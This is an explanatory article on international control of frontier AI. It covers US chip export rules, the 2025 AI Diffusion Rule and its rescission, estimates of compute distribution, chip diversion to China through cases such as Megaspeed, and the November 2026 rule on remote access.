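# International control of frontier AI: hosting, access and exclusion among allied and rival states

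## What can be controlled, and by whom

International control of frontier AI is governments' effort to decide where the most capable general-purpose AI models run and who may use them. Governments pursue it through export law, contracts with companies, agreements with other states and, occasionally, direct orders to developers. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It issued a worldwide licence system in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. In November 2026 it extended its rules to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

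The US government has more say over frontier AI than any other government because American companies lead in both models and chips. A handful of companies, most of them American (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), build the leading models. These models need compute, which means AI chips, the data centres that house them and the processing power they supply. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, chips from the American company Nvidia account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

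A government can control the chips, the data centres, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the access a developer sells over a network, or the decision to publish the weights for anyone to download. These options differ considerably in how fast a government can act and whether it can later reverse its decision. Much of the difference arises because AI uses chips in two ways, to train models and to run them.

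### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the finished model is called inference. When a user sends a question, the chips process it using the weights and return an answer.

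*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inference costs from training costs. Inference costs grow with the number of users and can be incurred in the countries where those users live. Training costs the same whether a country has one million users or a hundred million, and has to be paid for in one concentrated sum. The memo, which came partly from Oxford's AI governance programme, projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the chip cluster it runs on from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

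A state without a very large cluster cannot build a frontier model, though it may well be able to run one if it obtains the weights. A state that has the weights of an excellent model but few chips can serve it to only a few people. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training run.

Chip controls can also delay a rival from reaching a given level of capability, but they probably cannot prevent it permanently. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to the estimate used in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). At that rate, a training run that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. The controls have more effect on how far the rival trails the frontier, because each advance there still requires more compute than the last.

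### The five points of control

The United States has pressed hardest on chips. Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says this is because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, while know-how travels in papers, in conversation and in the heads of engineers. Chip designers and manufacturers control that supply chain, and the US government can reach most of them. It acts through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules. BIS can stop a shipment almost at once, for instance with an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that a specified export now needs a licence. The effect on the buyer is much slower, because the chips it already owns keep working. The loss builds up over years as those chips age and competitors add newer ones.

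BIS can reverse such a ban with a new rule. In January 2026 it eased its policy on certain chip exports to China, moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). A sale is harder to reverse, because the seller cannot recall a delivered chip. A customer who has started to develop a substitute may also continue after the ban ends, although output of the main Chinese substitute, Huawei's chips, is still small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (*Geopolitics of AI*).

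Both the operator of a data centre and the state where it is located have control over it. The host government can refuse permits or electricity. The US government can block the supply of chips that a planned site needs, and it can give orders to the operator if the operator is an American company. An operator can carry out an order to cut off a customer within hours or days, and can reverse it as quickly. A new data centre takes years to build, so a refusal at the planning stage harms the host far more than the state that refuses.

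The rule of November 2026 also gives BIS some control over chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre changes its customers. BIS cannot switch those chips off. Operators that already serve the restricted customers risk future export restrictions if they fail to get a licence in time, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threat is strong only for operators that plan to expand.

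The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model hold its weights. A government can ban their export overnight, but the ban works only until a copy leaves the country, because that copy can be copied again abroad. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the January 2025 rule added a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls it a control on "Super Intelligence (SI)" model weights, using what was then the US government's official term for AI, whatever its capability. BIS can now control the export of weights only case by case.

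Served access is the quickest of the five to cut and the easiest to restore. The user of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps, has only an account. The developer can end accounts in minutes, for one person or a whole country, and the developer's government can order it to. Abecassis and colleagues mention degraded service and the withholding of the best capabilities as milder forms of the same pressure. After a cut-off, users keep what they have learned from the model's answers, and they may be able to train a new model on those answers, a process called distillation. A ministry that has lost access once also has a reason to look for a supplier that cannot cut it off, even if the account works again a week later.

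A government can prevent the spread of an open-weight model only before its release. The developer decides whether to publish, though its government may be able to forbid it. After publication, anyone with enough compute can run the model, and no authority can recall the copies. Licences can still restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does by ruling out most military uses, but they are enforceable only against users a court can reach. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by some months. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push developers not to release model weights as that gap closes at dangerous levels of capability. American agencies can put pressure on American developers but have no comparable influence over the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

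### Why the site of a data centre matters

Whether chips are in Virginia or Abu Dhabi often doesn't matter to someone using them over a network, but it matters to the governments involved, mainly for legal reasons. The host state's courts and police have authority over the building, while the operator's home state has authority over the company. An S&P Global report on "compute sovereignty" gives the example of a server in Germany run by an American company, which can be subject to American legal process. Under the CLOUD Act, a US statute, American authorities can compel a company to disclose data that it keeps abroad. A country that hosts an American operator therefore gains some power over the site but still depends on Washington. The American government keeps its authority over the company but accepts that another state now has authority over the machines.

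In the extreme case, a host government can seize a data center within hours, whatever the contract says. An operator with warning can erase the weights and lock the management software, but the chips remain and can be used for other models. An American operator can withdraw its service from a site abroad but cannot easily bring the hardware home.

Theft is also a concern, because running a model requires a working copy of its weights at or near the site. Each additional site puts more staff, contractors and visitors near the machines, and protecting the weights from a capable intelligence service is much harder than protecting them from ordinary criminals.

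Given these risks, the case for building abroad rests largely on energy. AI data centres need a large, uninterrupted electricity supply, and Egan describes how permits and regulation in the United States slow its expansion. States with capital, spare energy and looser rules can offer a faster start. The delay caused by distance matters only for some uses. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a user 10,000 kilometres away waits at least a tenth of a second for the round trip. That is a nuisance in live speech or the control of machinery, but hardly noticeable in a written answer that takes several seconds to produce. It does not matter in training, where no user is waiting.

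### How American export law works

An export from the United States can require a licence (government permission for the transaction) because of any one of four things, namely what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

US export controls depend first on the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, with a code for each entry. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090 and computers that contain them are under 4A090. The controls apply to shipments from the United States, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also apply to many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign-direct product rules, which BIS amended in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, a foreign-made item, such as a chip from a factory in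 Taiwan, can fall under US law because American technology, software or equipment was used to produce it.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group A contains partner states. Group D contains states of concern: D:1 on general national-security grounds, D:4 because of missile technology, and D:5 because the United States has an arms embargo against them. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Group D also includes countries that are not enemies of the United States. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that BIS extended the chip controls in 2023 to countries in D:1 and D:4, which brought in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. By the autumn of 2026 advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS then added five more.

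A licence requirement can also depend on the recipient. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or a subsidiary of such a company, has needed a licence for these chips wherever it operates, so the requirement covers a Chinese firm's branch in Singapore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. There is also a catch-all based on end use. Under a May 2025 policy summarised in Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*, an exporter's knowledge that chips will train AI models can trigger a licence requirement or a penalty.

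These controls do not fit rented computing power very well, because a company that rents chips remotely receives no item. Heim contrasted AI chips with missiles, which a buyer has to possess, whereas a user of chips can "dial in remotely" from another country. The November 2026 rule deals with the problem indirectly, by requiring a licence for chips that go to a data centre whose restricted customers use more than a set amount of processing power.

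US export controls can also apply to technology that never leaves the country. If a company in the United States shows or explains controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export", and the rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents. It matters a great deal to AI developers because the profession is highly international. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A control on weights or technical knowledge that includes such releases can deny some of a company's own engineers access to its model.

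To decide which chips are advanced, BIS uses a measure of arithmetic speed, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation combines a multiplication and an addition, hence the factor of two in the formula. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both already, so in practice the score is the advertised speed times the bit length. The speed used must be the one for ordinary ("dense") calculation, since the advertised maximum often assumes that the chip can skip half the work. The full-power version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length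 ensures that a chip does not score higher or lower merely because it performs more operations at lower precision.

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, converted this into about 750 H100s, which roughly matches the 759 obtained by dividing the threshold by 15,800 TPP per chip. TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how useful a chip is for AI, so two chips with the same TPP may differ considerably in practice.

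### Who has the compute

Researchers also measure the world's compute in "H100-equivalents", so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million.

A November 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues says that the United States "controls" about 75 per cent of global capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The data do not fully support the word "controls". The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which sorts large clusters by their location in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, warns that a cluster's location does not establish who uses it, because many clusters are open to remote customers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Coverage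 is also thin. The memo's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, which together make up less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total.

In a newer estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to calculate that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the series, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

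Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of it is outside the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, a figure that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

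China can use more computing power than it owns. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2026, about a million of them rented abroad, as ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Two earlier estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* were near 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk said the number was reliable only to within a factor of ten. The United States leads beyond reasonable doubt on all these measures, but the size of China's share is uncertain, especially for smuggled and rented chips, where American controls are under most strain.

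An Oxford University study, reported by the Croatian magazine Mreža in *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found AI data centres in only 33 countries and compute suitable for training advanced models in 24.

### Five policies

Governments have responded to this distribution with five policies, usually in combination. They can deny rivals the chips, weights or access to hosted models that would let them catch up. They can sell widely, so that as many countries as possible rely on their technology rather than a competitor's. They can share with allies, giving chosen partners chips, early access or a role in testing that others do not get. They can build at home, aiming for "sovereign AI" that no foreign government can switch off. Or they can give control to a joint body through which several states develop or supervise frontier AI, with no state able to decide alone.

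Egan wants the United States to pursue the first three at once: keep frontier training at home and with the closest allies, supply partners with chips below that level, and keep China out. She recognizes that these aims can conflict, because heavy use of denial alienates the customers on whom wide sales depend and encourages them to look for other suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues, writing for those customers, think that no middle-sized state can afford frontier AI alone and that one which simply buys from Washington or Beijing remains exposed to a cut-off. They conclude that such states should build together.

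## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licence system, 2025–2026

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but waived or eased that requirement depending on who was buying and where. It was meant to deny chips to rivals, share them with allies and sell them to everyone else under one system. BIS issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration told BIS not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

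### Why BIS went beyond China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its earlier chip controls to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from the military and intelligence services of China and a few other states. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, also covers large numbers of chips sold to everyone else. BIS argued that any export adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is honest and the country is an ally with good controls of its own. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries that required no licence.

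BIS did not want to stop these exports, however, because it accepted that much of the benefit of AI would come from foreign companies and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It therefore tried to control where the largest clusters and the best weights were located, without restricting the use of models. A hospital in Brazil, for example, could still buy access to an American model over a network.

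### Three groups of countries

BIS placed 18 allies in a favoured group with the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Its two criteria for membership were government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and a national "ecosystem" that encouraged firms to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its partners. The second criterion is loose enough to admit or exclude almost any country, and BIS did not explain how any particular country had met or failed it.

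A company in the allied group could buy advanced chips without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The buyer and its ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in the group, so a Polish company could not use the exemption even for a data centre in Germany.

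BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, which include China. The remaining countries formed a middle group, which had about 120 members according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This group included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

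Buyers in the middle group needed no licence for small orders. Each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it was within the limit. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not raise its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications. The cap applied to the stock of working chips, so replacements for broken chips did not count towards it, and neither did chips exported before 2025. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The rule's list of governments that had done so was empty on the day of publication.

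### Approved data-centre operators

A country could host more computing power than the cap, because BIS gave separate allowances to "validated end users", data-centre operators it had vetted in advance. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into a universal and a national version.

Companies with headquarters in the United States or the allied group could apply for universal status, which let them build in any country outside Macau and Group D:5. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company with a million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 250,000 in the middle group,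 with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as the Emirates. It would have needed at least four host countries to place all 250,000.

National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but it covered one country at a time. Each operator had a ceiling that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these ceilings to match clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several operators could work in the same country, and none of their chips counted against the country's cap, which applied only to companies BIS had not vetted. A middle-group state on good terms with Washington could therefore have hosted many times its cap.

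In return, approved operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, vet staff who could enter the data centre unescorted, end any dependence on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips or networking equipment, and keep server areas windowless. National operators had to explain how they could verify that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS also required procedures to guard against the seizure of chips.

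### The cap in chips

The H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the country cap works out at 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the same rough figure. The other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit in the rule | TPP (millions) | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
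| National operator, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National operator, last quarter of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| National operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Fifty thousand H100s would be generous for a national research programme but not for a frontier developer. Colossus, the xAI site that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* ranked as the world's largest in March 2025, had about 200,000 AI chips. A middle-group country's three-year allowance was about a quarter of the number at that one existing site. BIS expected leading sites to keep growing. If its 2027 ceiling of 320,000 H100s was a year behind the frontier, it must have expected a leading cluster of roughly that size in 2026, more than six times the country cap. Newer chips would also have used up the cap faster.

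### The licence for model weights

The rule also introduced a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models, under a new control list entry, 4E091. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A training run of that size would take 30,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a little over three months.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below that level were already stored all over the world. BIS would presume denial of licences for weights above the threshold to any company from outside the allied group, reasoning that one theft could spread a model permanently. Companies from the United States and the allied group could store such weights anywhere except Macau and Group D:5 countries, provided the site met the security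 standards.

This control also applied to foreign models. BIS extended its foreign-direct product rules so that if a French company trained a model of this size in France on Nvidia chips, the weights would fall under American export law. BIS exempted permanent employees of American and allied-group companies from deemed-export controls on the weights, whatever their nationality.

BIS exempted open-weight models, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. No open-weight model was then known to have passed the threshold. BIS also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal it. This second exemption applied regardless of who had published the open-weight model, so a Chinese developer could have freed closed American models from US export controls by publishing an equally capable open-weight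 one.

The rule's chip cap left room to train models large enough to fall under its controls on model weights. A middle-group country that put its whole cap of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached the threshold for those controls, 10^26 operations, in about two months. Approved operators needed BIS's permission to train such a model there. For other buyers, BIS relied mainly on frontier models coming to need more computing power than the fixed cap allowed.

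### The case for the rule

The best argument for a worldwide licence is that partial controls tend to shift smuggling to countries without them. If Malaysia needs a licence and a neighbouring country does not, a smuggler can order through the neighbour. When every large order needs approval or a certificate, BIS at least learns where the chips are supposed to be. The limits on operators had a different purpose. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates wanted very large data centres, which was among the reasons for the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Operators had to keep three quarters of their computing power in the United States and allied countries, so no Gulf government could acquire authority over most of it.

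The exception for small orders weakens the argument about smuggling. Ten front companies with no visible connection to one another could together have obtained 17,000 H100s a year with ten certificates. Applying the limit to the parent company helps only if BIS can identify the parent. Jenner & Block listed ending low-volume exceptions among the possible changes in a replacement rule.

### Objections from industry

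Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it appeared, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it. They argued that it burdened American companies and would push other countries to use "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or build their own.

BIS had estimated that the rule would produce only 800 additional filings. The number of filings is a poor measure of the rule's cost because it leaves out the audits, staff vetting and building work that approved operators would have had to pay for.

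The fear of Chinese substitutes seems exaggerated for the years the caps covered, because Huawei still made too few chips for most countries to buy them in quantity. The senators had a better case over a longer period. A government that expects to run short of American chips in 2028 has a reason to pay for an alternative now. Large data centres take years to plan and build, but BIS had not announced any caps for the years after 2027.

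### Objections to the ranking

The ranking was itself a grievance for states in the middle group. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were in the allied group. Of the other 17, 14 were NATO allies of the United States, and the 17 included Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but under the rule a German company could not pass its chips to a Polish one without US permission. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

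ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* comments on the rule's uniform cap, which gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as Malta, with about half a million.

A defender of the rule can answer that the cap would have made no difference to most of these countries, including Malta, because few states planned to install as many as 50,000 H100s. A state that wanted more could give assurances or attract an approved operator. On this view, the rule seriously affected only a few countries with very large plans, such as India and the Gulf states, where the risk of diversion or political misuse justified closer scrutiny anyway.

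That is a fair answer about quantities, but it does not address the complaint about status. BIS could review the allowances every year and decide what counted as a sufficient assurance, so a Polish minister, unlike a German one, would have had to plan around decisions made in Washington. It is also unclear what BIS gained by treating Poland as a greater risk than Italy. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, BIS itself raised the objection about status, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

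Some ranking is probably unavoidable as long as the United States trusts some governments more than others. It could have admitted all EU and NATO members to the allied group, but it would then have had to trust many more national export authorities. Another option Jenner & Block mention was to negotiate with each country separately instead of publishing a list. This would have spared governments the public insult of a low ranking, but left them without a published rule to appeal to.

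### Suspension and rescission

BIS had issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. BIS had received 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Because companies did not yet have to comply, the new administration could drop the rule easily.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, instructed his staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a formal notice, as Reed Smith (2025) reported. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and announced a much simpler replacement. It also issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

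The replacement took far longer than had been suggested. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and replace them with a more streamlined framework. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Meanwhile the regulation still required licences worldwide, although BIS had said in a press release that it would not enforce it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional audit office, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress vote to overturn them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the regulation was a rule, and that BIS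 had never sent it to Congress. GAO also found that it could not yet review the planned rescission, because BIS had not carried it out.

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026, in the interim rule that also restricted rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the change takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened three days later.

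The rescission ends the worldwide licence requirement, the country groups and caps, the geographic limits on approved operators, and the licence requirement for model weights. Most of what remains predates the Diffusion Rule, including the definition of an advanced chip and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate.

BIS has nevertheless kept some of the rule's methods. It still adds up TPP to decide when a customer is large enough to matter, though the threshold is now 12 million, less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit for a small order. It also still distinguishes buyers by where their parent company is based. In November 2026 it introduced a new licence requirement for five countries that had all been in the middle group (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), but American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS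 every month.

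## China's access to American chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies can obtain American computing power by buying chips that BIS has licensed for sale to China, acquiring chips diverted through a third country, or renting time on chips in a foreign data centre. BIS has controlled sales since 2022, and diversion is plainly illegal. Rental was legally ambiguous until BIS restricted it in November 2026.

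### Licensed sales

BIS's first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. A year later BIS replaced the limit on link speed with one on "performance density", or processing power relative to the area of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The H800 exceeded the new limit, which took effect on 17 November 2023 under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

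Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 TPP, or 15 per cent of an H100. Its fast memory makes it better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, and in July promised to grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote this into its regulations on 15 January, with conditions. Production for China must not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must verify the chips' performance. The Bureau also capped the volume sold to China at 50 per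 cent of American sales.

There is no reliable public count of the H200s that have reached China under this policy. The cap sets only a maximum, and a licensed company may ship nothing.

The H200 is also much less powerful than Nvidia's newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts it at 15,832 TPP and the B300 at 54,000. A Chinese developer that wants to use the B300 has to buy smuggled chips or rent access from a data centre abroad.

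### Diversion and the Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 how Nvidia's chips can be diverted to China. Companies buy the chips, build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres or cloud companies, which could send them on. KBS World's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Admits AI Chips Were Diverted to China* reports that he blamed a "complicated supply chain".

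Freedom Bunker's *Mapping Alleged Chinese Spy Network Behind Banned Nvidia Chip Flows To China* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Aperia Cloud Services, a Singaporean company, bought 22 Dell servers containing H800s that ended up at a data centre in Shanghai. A Chinese company listed them among 193 servers that it pledged as collateral in January 2025. The list also included 52 servers from another American maker, Super Micro, containing H100s or H200s. The filings do not show how the Chinese company obtained the chips. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive in February 2025 on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

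If each of those 74 Dell and Super Micro servers held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the filings account for just under 600 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The trade is well documented, but its size is still largely inferred.

Alice Huang founded the parent of the Chinese company that pledged the servers, and gave up her shares in 2017. She was later an executive at Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting to several affairs, one of them with Alice Huang. US intelligence believes she is a spy for China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. He told legislators he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November,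 after eleven days.

What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed matters more for export control. *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (Qazinform, 2026) reports that, according to the Commerce and Justice departments, US authorities began investigating the firm in 2024. Jensen Huang says he learned of the investigation that year. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later.

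Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion. On 1 December 2026 he told House members under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the committee's account in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. He still said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted nothing. Nvidia first said that all the hardware Megaspeed had bought was where it should be, and later that it had identified "substantially" all of it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Trump administration has published no evidence that the firm diverted chips.

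The administration nevertheless put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive goods under US export control. According to the filing described in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. BIS will normally refuse licences for the seven companies.

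Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that listing Megaspeed would have almost no effect, because BIS had left out a designation that extends the listing to foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the foreign-direct product rules already cover advanced AI chips, wherever they are made. On that reading, the omission matters only for weaker chips. The listing also means that Megaspeed's license applications will normally be refused rather than judged case by case.

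### Why rental was a grey area

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting computing power in other countries. As sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review, and many of the new data centres there served Chinese customers.

BIS had given these operators good reason to think that they were acting lawfully. It had advised that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", as WilmerHale quotes it. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules.)

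The licence requirement of November 2023 applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the text of the control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a site abroad, which would receive the chips itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that when BIS confirmed the requirement in May 2026, it told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had.

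### The remote-access rule

BIS announced its new rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published four days later. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

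A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides on applications case by case. The requirement covers data centres in Norway as well as Thailand, including those run by American operators. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Chinese companies can therefore still rent computing power in the United States that they may no longer be able to rent in countries such as Malaysia.

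The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use, so this part of the rule does not affect an operator with 100,000 H100s and no such customers. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that digital links are enough for sites to count as linked. Otherwise an operator could stay under the threshold by offering a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of ten sites and letting it use them together.

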